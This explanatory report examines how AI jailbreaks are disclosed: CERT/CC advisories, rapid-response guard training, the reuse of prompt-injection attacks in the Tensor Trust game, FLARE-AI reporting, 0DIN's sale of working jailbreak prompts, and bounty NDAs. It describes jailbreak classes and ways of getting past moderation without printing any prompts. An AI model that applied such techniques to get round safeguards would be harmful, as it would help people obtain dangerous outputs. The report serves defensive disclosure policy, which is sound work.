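CERT/CC judged the jailbreaks to be low in severity on their own, but thought their reach across so many services increased the risk. It left the CVE number and severity score fields empty in the advisory's data record.

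| Level of detail | Time Bandit | Inception and Liddle's jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| That a flaw exists | Yes | Yes |
| Affected systems and severity | ChatGPT-4o; no score | Eight services by brand name, without versions; "low severity" |
| General class of technique | Several paragraphs, including conditions that made success likelier | A few sentences on each |
| Detection rule or fix | Only that OpenAI had mitigated the flaw | Only that unnamed companies had changed their services |
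| Exact prompt | No | No |
| Harmful output | Topics only | Topics only |
| Client's identity and setup | No client named | No client named |

CERT/CC withheld the exact prompts, in line with its old rule about exploits, but that rule gives less protection against jailbreaks. Someone who reads a general description of a software bug still has to write code to exploit it. A jailbreak consists of ordinary sentences, so a detailed account of how to steer the conversation is already close to a working attack. CERT/CC's description of Time Bandit gives more of this detail than other companies needed for a warning.

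Deployers got very little they could use. They learned that a class of attack worked on the model behind their product, but not which versions resisted it, how to detect it or how to test for it.

### What deadlines achieve in software

Software makers do not bear all the harm that flaws in their products cause, so they may take longer to release a patch than their customers would like. Arora, Telang and Xu model this problem in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*. A planner acting in the public interest decides how long to keep a flaw secret, and the maker decides in response when to release a patch. In the model, the length of the secrecy period affects both how soon the patch arrives and how good it is, so a body like CERT/CC can influence makers without legal power over them.

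Arora and Telang, with Krishnan and Yang, also used data on flaws from 2001 to 2003 to test whether makers patch faster after public disclosure than after a private report. Their statistical analysis, published in 2010, estimated that disclosure made a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to appear at any given moment. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software-engineering data, plotted how long the flaws in that study survived and found that the raw curves did not fit the popular belief that publicity speeds up patching. However, raw curves will make private reports look more effective than they are if finders report the most dangerous flaws privately and makers patch those flaws first.

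Speed is not the only consideration, because a published flaw also attracts attackers. In *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2004) set out to study makers' tendency to patch together with attackers' tendency to exploit.

The case for deadlines also depends on how long a secret is likely to last. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) estimated how often a second party independently finds the same software flaw. The rate was 12.7 percent across the full dataset, 10.8 percent for the Chrome browser between 2009 and 2017, and 21.9 percent for the Android operating system between 2016 and 2017. Earlier estimates had ranged from 1 to 9 percent. For Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of the repeat discoveries came within a month of the original disclosure.

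Roughly one in eight flaws in the dataset had more than one known finder. A maker that keeps a hundred flaws secret should therefore expect someone else to know of about a dozen of them. The true figure may well be higher, since attackers who find a flaw have no reason to report it.

AI has probably made these estimates out of date. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes the 2026 disclosure of "Dirty Frag", a flaw in Linux. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim had agreed on a five-day embargo with Linux distributors. Within hours, others who had independently found the same class of flaw published it, before any distributor had a patch ready. Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day.

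Software maintainers disagree about whether embargoes are pointless. In April 2026, Jeremy Stanley wrote to an open-source security mailing list about a "seemingly unending deluge" of AI-assisted reports. Greg (2026), another participant, replied that giving up embargoes would cause more interruptions without reducing the workload or getting fixes out sooner. Greg added that emergency work is so demanding that maintainers need to save it for real emergencies.

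The estimates of rediscovery cover only software flaws, and jailbreaks may behave differently.

Looking for a jailbreak takes no programming skill, so several people are probably more likely to find the same jailbreak than the same software flaw. A disclosure deadline may also put less pressure on an AI developer than on a software vendor, because customers who learn of a software flaw can demand a patch that they can install and check, whereas an AI developer can answer a jailbreak report with just the word "mitigated".

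### When a fix is hard

Shevlane and Dafoe warned against copying disclosure habits from software to AI in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They were writing about AI research in general, after OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, and its critics borrowed their arguments for openness from the same field.

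Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether publishing a piece of knowledge will help attackers or defenders more. Attackers gain little if they would have found it anyway or cannot use it. Defenders gain more if publication brings in people to work on a solution, and if an effective solution exists and is easy to spread.

Software flaws are good candidates for disclosure by these standards. A patch often takes only weeks, removes the flaw completely and reaches many users through automatic updates. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with the case of a researcher who in 2003 published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace each building's master-key system, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

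They tentatively conclude that publication will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which people cannot patch as they would software.

Jailbreaks fall somewhere between the software bug and the master key. The weakness comes from the way models work, so it is hard to remove, and that counts against publication. But the developer of a hosted model can change its safeguards for every user at once, so a partial fix spreads even faster than a software patch. People who have already downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it without the fix, so that case looks much more like the master key.

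The level of detail also matters. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use a piece of knowledge but not to discover it. Anyone can use a working prompt, but it takes skill to use a short description of its class. Their argument therefore supports withholding prompts, but is a much weaker reason to conceal a jailbreak's existence.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse finders sometimes give for full publication, that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They ask researchers to consider which decision they would want the whole field to make.

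### Blocking a class from one example

Their argument is weaker if defenders can block jailbreaks quickly. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a developer that had seen one successful jailbreak could stop others like it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave base their hope for filters on this kind of method.

The researchers used six jailbreak strategies against three models of the time, including GPT-4o. A separate model, the guard, checked each prompt before the main model received it. For each strategy, the researchers took one successful example and had another language model generate up to 1,000 variations of it, aimed at different harmful requests. They then trained the guard on these variations and harmless prompts.

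This cut the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by a factor of more than 240. For altered versions that the guard had not seen, such as those with the request in a different code, the success rate fell by a factor of more than 15. The guard refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. Without the variations, an average of 12 percent of attacks still succeeded after training, compared with about 1.3 percent with the full set.

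Simpler filters did worse. In one method, a language model wrote text patterns to search for. The patterns worked well on attacks that resembled the example but much less well on altered ones, which fits David C's objection to such filters.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) helps explain why it matters so much whether a fix covers a whole class. In one of its examples, a system has *N* possible attacks and each round of testing turns up one of them at random. If every repair stops only the attack that the testers found, and *k* attacks remain, the next new one takes *N*/*k* rounds to find on average. Repairing everything then takes

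*N* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*)

rounds. For 1,000 attacks that is about 7,500 rounds. If the attacks fall into ten equal families and one repair stops a whole family, the same sum with *N* = 10 gives about 29 rounds. Real attacks are not equally easy to find, and real repairs sometimes fail, so the numbers only illustrate the size of the possible gain. A large family that testers rarely come across may still stay open for a long time.

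Peng and colleagues acknowledged that their method assumes the developer notices a successful jailbreak soon afterward and can update its safeguards quickly. It is a poor defense where one harmful answer is enough to cause a disaster. Attackers who know how the guard learns may also design attacks to evade it. The altered attacks in the experiment came from the researchers' own list, not from people trying to beat the new guard.

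The most important result for disclosure is that one real example was enough. CERT/CC's procedure suits this well because the developer needs that example and the public does not, and CERT/CC forwards reports to the affected companies but publishes only a description. A deployer that runs its own guard could also use the example, but it sees only the public advisory.

### How long a fix holds

A detector that stops current jailbreaks may miss later ones. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) introduced a test for this, using dated snapshots of a website where people used to share jailbreaks. The paper reports that a few people typically discover a jailbreak and many others then adopt it. Because labeling new examples by hand is expensive, it proposes having the detector label new data itself and continually retraining it on those labels. On this view, a fix for a jailbreak needs regular maintenance,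 and a report that a company "has mitigated" one is accurate only as of the test date.

Recent work on software shows that a repair can stop the original attack and still leave other ways in. *P2Patch* (2026) tested automated repairs that had passed their own check. In two-fifths of runs, further testing found a way around the repair. In four runs, testing was still finding new ways around it when it reached the four-round limit.

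*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) set an AI attacker against an AI defender that could change the code. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender made a change. The same agents continued from round to round, so the attacker could learn as it went and the rounds were not independent trials. The attacker could also read each repair, which outsiders usually cannot do with a hosted model. Even so, a coordinator should ask for a retest with new variations of a jailbreak before telling the public it is fixed.

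*What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about attacks written in ordinary language. It analyzes 563,349 attack records from Tensor Trust, an online game that ran on models from 2023 and early 2024. Each player wrote instructions telling a language model to guard a virtual bank account, and tried to talk other players' models into granting access. Players could read the full text of every attack on their own account, much as a client can read a red-team report.

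The records helped players defend themselves. Players who returned within a week of a successful attack changed their defense in 78 percent of cases. The success rate of similar attacks against them then fell by 24.5 percentage points relative to other defenders, though they were still far from immune.

Players also used the records to attack. Within a week, they had reused 10.0 percent of the attacks that had beaten them against somebody else, compared with 0.03 percent of similar attacks that were circulating at the time but had never reached them. In 23.2 percent of the successful hijacks in the analysis, the attacker used a text they had first received as a victim. Most of the reuse came from players who were already active attackers.

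The game rewarded players for attacking each other, whereas a company that receives a report from CERT/CC has much less reason to use it against a competitor. The reuse rate is therefore little evidence of how developers behave. It is more relevant to wide distribution lists, where a single careless or hostile recipient can leak or misuse the report.

Chen and colleagues suggest testing reports that describe the technique without the full text. Such reports would be safer to circulate but would not give developers the working example that Peng and colleagues' method needs. CERT/CC could send the exact prompt only to companies that will use it to retrain or test their safeguards, and send a description to everyone else on its early list.

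## FLARE-AI and 0DIN: sending one report to many companies

CERT/CC told seven companies about the Inception jailbreak on the finder's behalf, though 33 days passed between the first notice and the last. Many finders never involve a coordinator. Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers did not know OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and knew even less about bodies such as CERT/CC. Without a coordinator, a finder has to warn each company separately. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) that a transferable flaw may need to be reported to a dozen organizations, and that filling in the forms could take a day or more.

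According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, people who find flaws tend either to email the developer privately, after which nobody hears of the flaw again, or to post it on social media. Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI), a free website, so that finders could send one form to everyone affected. Mozilla's 0DIN buys jailbreaks from finders, contacts the developers itself and sells the details to subscribers.

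### Twelve ways to report a flaw

Before building FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security bodies and public databases of AI failures. Only three accept anonymous reports. Nine offer a route to public disclosure, and eight have a process for sharing reports with other organizations. OpenAI's form on the bug-bounty site Bugcrowd has 7 fields, while the one for MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI, has 53. The forms also use different categories, so a finder can't simply copy answers from one form to another.

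The figure of eight overstates how common sharing is, because it counts every organization that has a process, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and developers seldom seem to pass reports to competitors. Only the Google and CERT/CC forms have a field for whether the finder has disclosed the problem publicly or is about to, although recipients called this critical for deciding which reports to handle first.

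The team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, mostly in North America and Europe, between June and August 2025. The experts included staff from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Red-teamers tried early versions of FLARE-AI by reporting flaws they had already found. They wanted a short form, because a long one discourages people from reporting. The companies that would receive the reports wanted more detail.

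### Filling in the form

FLARE-AI's compromise is a form that changes with the finder's answers. The finder first answers yes or no to whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine which of four types the report is: real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard. The bank's testing firm would answer that the flaw has caused no harm, because its attack was only a test, but that someone with bad intent could use it, so the firm would presumably file a vulnerability report. It would then see questions about attackers that someone reporting bad medical advice would not.

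The firm would have to fill in only six fields, but could fill in up to 30. The optional fields include how to reproduce the failure, how often it occurs and whether the finder plans to publish. Finders rate severity separately for individuals and for society. Academics had pointed out that a fault such as a model's tendency to flatter can look minor in one conversation but become severe at scale.

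The firm gets a file in a standard machine-readable format. The website can convert it for CERT/CC and other recipients, who can then load it into their own systems without retyping it. The website also suggests recipients based on the firm's answers, but the firm decides who gets the report. The firm can instead download the file and handle everything itself.

The suggestions depend on what the finder knows. When a finder names a model, the website adds its developer to the list, but a firm that tested only one model may not know which other developers to include. Lauren McIlvenny, who advised the project, points out in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that finders do not usually check whether other companies' products share a weakness. In the FLARE-AI design, a report of a universal flaw triggers CERT/CC's process for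 cases with many affected companies, but somebody first has to recognize it as universal. The bank's tool library would be even harder to handle, since Longpre and colleagues leave flaws that spread through the AI supply chain to future work.

Because of the legal risk, FLARE-AI does not accept reports that involve child sexual abuse material and directs the finder to the proper authorities. Some child-safety experts had suggested splitting such a report in two. The finder would send the evidence to an authority, such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and file a cleaned version through FLARE-AI that named only the model and the type of risk. Rejecting the whole report is safer for the finder, but FLARE-AI then cannot warn other developers about the flaw.

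### Who sees the exploit detail

Longpre and colleagues state that FLARE-AI does not keep a central collection of unfixed flaws, which would be an obvious target for attackers. A finder can create and download a report without leaving a copy on the server. However, the paper's technical appendix describes ways for recipients to search for reports and export them in bulk, which requires a stored copy somewhere. Finders should therefore assume that a report they send through the website may stay on a server.

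Developers receive the full technical details, while incident databases receive only the public information. This division is sensible because a database can record a pattern of failures without a working attack. But a finder who sends the exact prompt to a dozen developers creates a dozen copies, each only as secure as the company holding it. The steps to reproduce a flaw are optional, so a cautious finder could leave the prompt out of the report and give it to developers who ask.

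The system scans free text for personal information, so it might catch a customer's name in the bank's finding. But the bank's own name and a description of its agent's tools are not personal information, so the testing firm would have to remove those itself.

FLARE-AI's promise of anonymity is harder to assess. After the consultation, the team made contact details optional. Yet the appendix lists a "reporter identifier" among the required fields, and its sample report shows an email address in plain text. The appendix also says that identifiers will be "hashed", or turned into codes that nobody can directly reverse. But if the identifier is an email address, someone who suspects a particular person can hash that person's address and compare the codes, unless the system adds a secret value before hashing. A finder who badly needs to stay unknown would be safer downloading the report and sending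 it another way, but then a developer who can't reproduce the failure will have nobody to ask.

### A form without a center

FLARE-AI launched on July 1, 2026, as a demonstration. It produced a list of suggested recipients but, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledged, could deliver reports to only the few organizations that had agreed to receive them. One is CERT/CC, which can coordinate disclosure if it takes the case. For someone who has found a transferable flaw, this link to CERT/CC may be the most useful part of FLARE-AI so far. The researchers have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes.

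Earlier proposals were more ambitious. In 2024, Cattell and colleagues described "coordinated flaw disclosure", which would extend coordinated disclosure beyond security bugs to other failures of AI models. Developers would publish what each model is for and what counts as a flaw, and an independent panel would settle disputes. Cattell and colleagues expected developers and finders to resolve the vast majority of cases without the panel. Hundreds of red-teamers tried the process, including the panel, at the DEF CON hacker conference that year.

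A 2025 paper by 34 authors proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center to pass standardized reports to everyone affected. The paper also called on developers to protect responsible researchers and pay for reports of flaws, as Longpre and Appel explained.

FLARE-AI provides the standard report and handles some of the delivery. It accepts any kind of flaw, but a recipient can still deny that a jailbreak is a vulnerability, as DeepSeek did with Inception. The panel proposed in 2024 could have ruled on that dispute. FLARE-AI also doesn't replace the staff of a coordination center, who would work out which companies a flaw affects and follow up with those that don't answer.

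### Buying and selling jailbreaks

0DIN, the 0Day Investigative Network, does have staff who check flaws and contact developers. Mozilla founded it in 2024. It pays finders $500 to $15,000 for flaws in widely used AI models and applications. A finder can send an outline and learn within three business days whether the flaw qualifies. 0DIN then tries to verify the full report within two weeks. Once it has a contract with the finder, it tries to notify the developer.

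0DIN's *AI Bug Bounty* lists attacks that work on models from different providers in the $2,500 tier, five times the lowest reward. This gives finders a reason to check whether a flaw transfers, whereas FLARE-AI relies on their goodwill. In return, finders must keep the details confidential until 0DIN's coordinated publication date. Until then, they can't warn other affected developers themselves, so those developers depend on 0DIN to do it.

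Finders can stay anonymous in public, but 0DIN requires government-issued identification before it pays them. Its terms also exclude anyone who has a business relationship with the maker of the flawed product. The bank's testing firm therefore couldn't sell 0DIN a flaw in the bank's own agent.

The public 0DIN record *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Wiki Framing and Stepwise Escalation" Tactic* names the class of technique in its title but omits the prompt. The table compares this kind of record with what 0DIN offers paying subscribers.

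| Level of detail | Typical public record | Paid subscription |
|---|---|---|
| That a flaw exists | After 0DIN considers a model flaw mitigated | Often much earlier |
| Affected systems and severity | Models, severity, topics tested | The same, plus how reliably the attack works |
| General class of technique | Short summary and category | Step-by-step explanation of why it works |
| Detection rule or fix | No | Detection signatures and filter rules |
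| Exact prompt | No | Yes, with variants |
| Harmful output | No | Sample responses |
| Client's identity and setup | No client named | Leaked instructions from AI products in use |

The leaked instructions are the written instructions that operators give their models, and 0DIN's subscribers can browse them by vendor. The subscription can therefore expose the commercial secrets of a company that never hired a tester or agreed to share anything.

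In August 2026, 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* page showed 92 public reports and 767 hidden ones, so the public could read roughly one in nine. On the same page, 0DIN promised customers "hundreds of days of early access".

In May 2026, 0DIN began offering its public records as a free weekly download. Most contain only a summary, but a small approved set includes the prompts, the models' responses and detection signatures (Thal, 2026, *Public Disclosures Corpus on Hugging Face and Mozilla Data Collective*). 0DIN checks which records are fit for full release, but it doesn't choose who reads them. This approach makes sense for old jailbreaks that no longer work, and it gives researchers without a budget something to test their defenses on.

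### Who can buy a working prompt

Unpublished prompts need tighter control. The June 2025 version of 0DIN's *Master Services Agreement* allows an individual to accept it with a click. The agreement bars Mozilla's direct competitors, forbids customers from sharing or reselling the material, and requires lawful use. These rules give Mozilla grounds to act against a customer who leaks a prompt, but they do not establish in advance why the customer wants it. 0DIN may still screen buyers when it sells them a plan.

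The sales material suggests a fairly broad audience. Product Hunt's launch listing, *0DIN.ai Threat Intel*, recommended the feed to "offensive operators" as well as defenders. The listing mentions penetration testers, who attack systems with permission and have a good reason to buy working attacks, but a criminal could claim to be one.

The size of the collection adds to the risk. By June 2026 it held more than 800 reports and 1,300 sample prompts (Thal, 2026, *The 0DIN Threat Feed, Live Inside Microsoft PyRIT*). PyRIT is Microsoft's toolkit for red-teaming AI, and a subscriber can load the whole feed into it with one access key. Someone who stole that key could download a large number of attacks before anyone noticed. 0DIN requires a second login factor and limits how fast subscribers can download, which reduces the danger but doesn't remove it.

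### Whether developers hear first

0DIN first sends an affected developer only an overview of the flaw. A developer that responds can request the full report. This avoids sending a working attack to an unattended inbox, but a developer that misses the message doesn't get the details it needs to reproduce the failure.

0DIN gives the maker of an application up to 120 days before publishing a flaw in it. If three attempts to reach the maker over two weeks fail, 0DIN publishes within 30 days. It sets no deadline for flaws in models and publishes them only when it decides, in its "sole discretion", that they no longer materially affect mainstream models.

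Customers who see such a report hundreds of days before the public may therefore have a prompt that still works. Figueroa (2025) wrote in *ODIN Product Launch* that a new jailbreak would enter the feed within hours of 0DIN's researchers validating it. 0DIN does not promise in its terms that developers will learn of a jailbreak before subscribers do. When 0DIN buys a jailbreak from an outside finder, it contacts the developer only after agreeing a contract with the finder, and the developer must then request the details.

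The public record in the table's example dates disclosure to March 13, 2025, and publication to August 6, 146 days later. It also lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September. 0DIN must have added that model afterward, so a jailbreak it had considered mitigated may have worked again on a newer model.

### What selling access does to incentives

Bounties give finders a reason to report a jailbreak privately instead of posting it for attention. Subscriptions also help deployers, who can use real prompts to check their own products or train the kind of filter Peng and colleagues tested.

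0DIN has more to sell while a report stays hidden, which gives it a reason to delay publication. It advertises subscriptions using the number of hidden reports, and it alone decides when a flaw in a model is ready to publish. This does not show that 0DIN has delayed a report to protect sales. It also has reasons to publish, since its customers want the models they use to become safer and finders may stop submitting jailbreaks if they never get public credit.

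Small developers and deployers are at a disadvantage. If 0DIN identifies a developer as affected, that developer can request the report, but a company whose model nobody tested may have to subscribe to find out whether the attack works on that model. FLARE-AI doesn't charge recipients, but it has no comparable staff to test the flaw on their models.

0DIN could reduce the conflict of interest by giving affected developers the full report before subscribers and by setting a publication deadline for model flaws, as it already does for applications. When a deadline passed before a fix was ready, as some would, 0DIN could name the affected models and describe the flaw in very general terms but still withhold the prompt.

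## Bug bounties and client contracts: what testers may disclose

Finders who sell a jailbreak to 0DIN agree to keep it confidential until 0DIN publishes it. Those who report directly to the affected company have to follow that company's rules, if it has any. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for such rules at 264 companies that make AI products, drawn from lists by Gartner, a market-research firm. They searched company websites, bug-bounty platforms and the wider web, up to August 2025.

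Ninety-six of the 264 companies (36 percent) had no public way to report a flaw, not even a contact address. Forty-eight (18 percent) had a policy that mentioned AI flaws. Among companies that train models, about half had such a policy and only 8 percent had no reporting channel.

The study's figure for jailbreaks, 27 percent in scope, is easy to misread because it covers only the 11 policies that mention them. Three accept jailbreak reports and eight exclude them, while the other 37 policies that discuss AI leave the question open. So about one company in 90 expressly invited jailbreak reports. Prompt injection was accepted more often, in 10 of 14 policies, probably because it often leads to stolen data, which companies already know how to handle.

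A company whose policy leaves AI out may still accept a report about it, but the finder can't know this in advance. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had such a policy and still fixed a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code.

Piao and colleagues found several reasons in company policies for excluding AI flaws. Eight companies wanted proof of real impact, seven regarded the behavior as expected, and five objected that nobody could reproduce it reliably. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. The argument about sessions is sound when the user is the only possible victim, but not when the user wants instructions for a weapon.

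### Bounties that require silence

OpenAI and Anthropic exclude jailbreaks from their ordinary bug bounties, but both pay for universal jailbreaks that could help someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic's program covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 in April to the first participant to find one prompt that made the model answer five biosafety questions in a fresh chat without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the program permanent, extended it to GPT-5.6 and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

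Everyone OpenAI accepts must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Under the April terms, "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." OpenAI (2025) used the same sentence for an earlier bounty. The July 2026 announcement mentions an NDA without describing it, so the scope has probably stayed the same. The quoted sentence includes no end date and no exception for flaws OpenAI has fixed, though the agreement itself may be more detailed.

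Anthropic offered selected researchers up to $25,000 to attack unreleased filters (Anthropic, 2025). In May 2025 it moved the researchers to a new program for its next model, Claude Opus 4. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, participants may not disclose any jailbreak outside the program "without express consent", even after Anthropic has resolved it.

Taken literally, both sets of terms forbid participants from revealing even the first of the seven levels of detail, that a flaw exists. They also make it risky to warn another developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it legally unclear whether a participant whose prompt gets past GPT-5.6's safeguards may tell Google that the same prompt works on Gemini. Anyone who wants to warn several developers should get written permission before submitting anything.

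OpenAI (2026) takes reports of agent flaws through a separate public bounty for safety problems, which it opened in March 2026. The bounty accepts prompt injections that hijack OpenAI's agents at least half the time, but excludes jailbreaks. The threshold filters out flukes, but also excludes an attack that works one time in three, which an attacker could simply repeat.

### Anthropic's more open channels

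Anthropic gives finders more freedom outside the CBRN bounty. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) asks anyone who finds a flaw in several AI services to report it separately to each company, and promises never to restrict reports of similar flaws elsewhere. The May 2026 terms of Anthropic's security bounty repeat the promise, but forbid finders to tell any third party about a flaw in Anthropic's own systems until the company gives written permission.

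A finder can obey both rules by testing the second company's product and reporting only what happened there. The second company then gets what it needs to fix its product, but doesn't learn that Claude has the same flaw, which might have made it take the report more seriously.

Both documents exclude jailbreaks and ask people to report them by email instead. Anthropic offers no reward for these emailed reports and doesn't clearly state which of the policy's promises apply to people who send them. But because the email address exists, Barton-Cooper and Gleave slightly overstate the problem when they write that researchers outside the bounties have nowhere safe to report a CBRN jailbreak.

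In 2026 Anthropic opened another program, for cyber jailbreaks of its model Claude Fable 5, after an alleged cyber jailbreak led the US government to cut off access to the model. The table compares the program's terms, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe them, with those of the two weapons bounties.

| | OpenAI's biology bounty | Anthropic's CBRN bounty | Anthropic's cyber jailbreak program |
|---|---|---|---|
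| Who can take part | Accepted applicants | Invited researchers | Anyone |
| Top reward | $50,000 | $25,000 in the spring 2025 round | None |
| NDA | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publication | No date or exception stated | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | Once the finder and Anthropic agree on timing |
| Reports to other developers | Unclear | Unclear | Allowed |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference, since Anthropic badly needed to show the government a credible process for cyber jailbreaks. Safety is another reason to treat the two fields differently, because developers can patch a software flaw that a jailbroken model reveals, but no comparable fix exists for a pathogen recipe. That is a good reason to keep prompts and outputs secret for longer in biology, but a poor reason to stop a finder from privately warning another developer whose model gives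 the same answers.

Other large developers offer finders even less. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programs. Google relies on feedback buttons inside its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them, they received no acknowledgment and found no place to describe the method behind a bad answer. SpaceXAI provides an email address, but Barton-Cooper got only an automated reply when he sent his report about chemical-weapon guidance there. That report was serious enough to deserve a personal reply, though one case is little evidence of how SpaceXAI treats reports in general.

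### Protection from legal action

A safe harbor is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow a policy's rules. Piao and colleagues found one in 67 percent of the policies that mention AI, but in only 18 percent of the others. Overall, roughly 54 of the 264 companies, or one in five, had one. Piao and colleagues identified safe harbors by section headings, so they may have missed promises made elsewhere in a document.

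These promises have limits. Anthropic alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. Its policy also places adversarial testing of its models out of scope, so someone who jailbreaks Claude and reports the jailbreak can't be sure the safe harbor applies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave see the same problem at other developers. A company can also promise only that it won't take action itself, which doesn't bind prosecutors or other companies whose products the researcher tests.

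Some rules are vague enough to worry careful testers. For example, one policy in the study bans "any actions that could potentially harm our LLM systems", which could include red teaming.

A finder who followed Google Project Zero's practice and published after 90 days, whether or not the flaw was fixed, would break Anthropic's rule about waiting for written confirmation and might lose the safe harbor. Yet when Anthropic reports flaws in other people's software, it aims to publish details after 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, though a patch can change the date. Anthropic can defend the difference for jailbreaks, which are harder to fix, but its rule about written confirmation also covers ordinary software flaws in its own systems.

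Hired testers need to consider legal protection too. The bank in the running example can authorize its testing firm to attack the bank's agent, but the model behind the agent runs on the developer's servers, under the developer's terms of use. Before the test, the firm and the bank should agree on who will ask the developer for permission. If the developer notices attacks it hasn't permitted, it may suspend the bank's account.

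### The case for narrower agreements

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would still have NDAs keep prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but with two exceptions. Testers could tell governments, and they could report a jailbreak to every developer whose models it affects. They also want bounties to run all year and cover many kinds of harm, and they want developers to routinely share jailbreak data with each other.

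Barton-Cooper and Gleave draw on the history of software security, where finders used to accept an embargo of a few months but could privately warn other affected companies during it. Bug-bounty NDAs have eroded that custom. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA to tell a company about its own flaws, particularly when payment isn't certain. If skilled testers agree with her, strict terms could lead to fewer reports, or more jailbreaks posted on social media. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote one interested person who thought an NDA for OpenAI's biology bounty was "a lot to ask", but they have no figures for how many people stay away.

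They also object that developers grade jailbreaks themselves, often by criteria outsiders can't see, and have a commercial reason to be lenient. They want each developer to publish its criteria in enough detail for an outside expert to apply them, and ideally to let finders appeal to an independent expert. The developer's leadership would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and published totals would include each such decision.

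Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks scores how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily somebody could turn it into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could find it. A technique that a trusted finder keeps confidential scores zero for ease of discovery, and one that is already public scores the maximum, so publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity score. This is reasonable as a measure of current danger, but a developer could use it to argue that every finder should stay silent. A separate score for how bad the flaw would be if it leaked would help prevent this.

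The most ambitious part of the proposal is a clearinghouse, an independent body that would take reports from outsiders about any developer's models. It would check who the finders are, grade their reports by one standard and tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help finders publish, and it would pay them from a fund supplied by the developers. It could also host shared data for training filters, and publish how often each model fails and how long fixes take.

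The clearinghouse would do much of the work that FLARE-AI leaves to the finder, and its figures on repair times would fill a gap in CERT/CC's jailbreak advisories. But it would have to store working jailbreaks for every major model, the kind of central collection that Longpre and colleagues avoided. Identity checks would deter finders who need to stay anonymous. Paying bounties with the developers' money could also make the clearinghouse reluctant to annoy them, unless the developers committed the funds for several years at a time.

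Developers have legitimate reasons for secrecy. An early leak could help someone do serious harm. Testers may see unreleased safeguards, as in Anthropic's 2025 bounty, and the five questions in OpenAI's challenge probably reveal what the company considers dangerous. An old jailbreak may also become useful again, as one of 0DIN's public records suggests.

These reasons support long or even permanent secrecy for the exact prompt and the harmful output, but not for the fact that a developer received and fixed a universal jailbreak. The strongest objection to privately warning other developers is that a finder might send a working biological jailbreak to a poorly secured inbox. A clearinghouse with secure delivery would address that risk better than a looser NDA.

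Looser terms and more paid work would benefit people like Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Barton-Cooper has red-teamed several developers' models, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for OpenAI, other developers and governments. Their experience also makes them well placed to describe how developers treat reports, and Gleave is criticizing companies that his organization works for.

### What a testing contract covers

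A hired tester deals with a client as well as a developer, and the client usually wants more secrecy than the developer does. A typical security testing contract treats everything the client provides as confidential, including system designs, passwords and customer data. The results are normally confidential too, and often so is the fact that a test took place. The usual exceptions are information that is already public, that the tester developed independently, or that the law requires the tester to reveal.

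Ownership can also limit what testers disclose. Clients commonly own the written report, while testers commonly keep their own tools and general methods, which they need for work with other clients. Ownership is less clear for a new weakness in another company's model, because the tester found it with its own methods but on the client's time and in the client's system. If the contract assigns all "results" to the client, the tester probably needs the client's consent to tell anyone about the weakness, including the company that could fix it.

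People who submit a report to Anthropic's security bounty must declare that they are the rightful author of the work and let Anthropic share the details with third parties to get the flaw fixed. A testing firm whose client owns the findings may be unable to accept those terms honestly. If the firm leaves client details in the report, third parties could receive those too.

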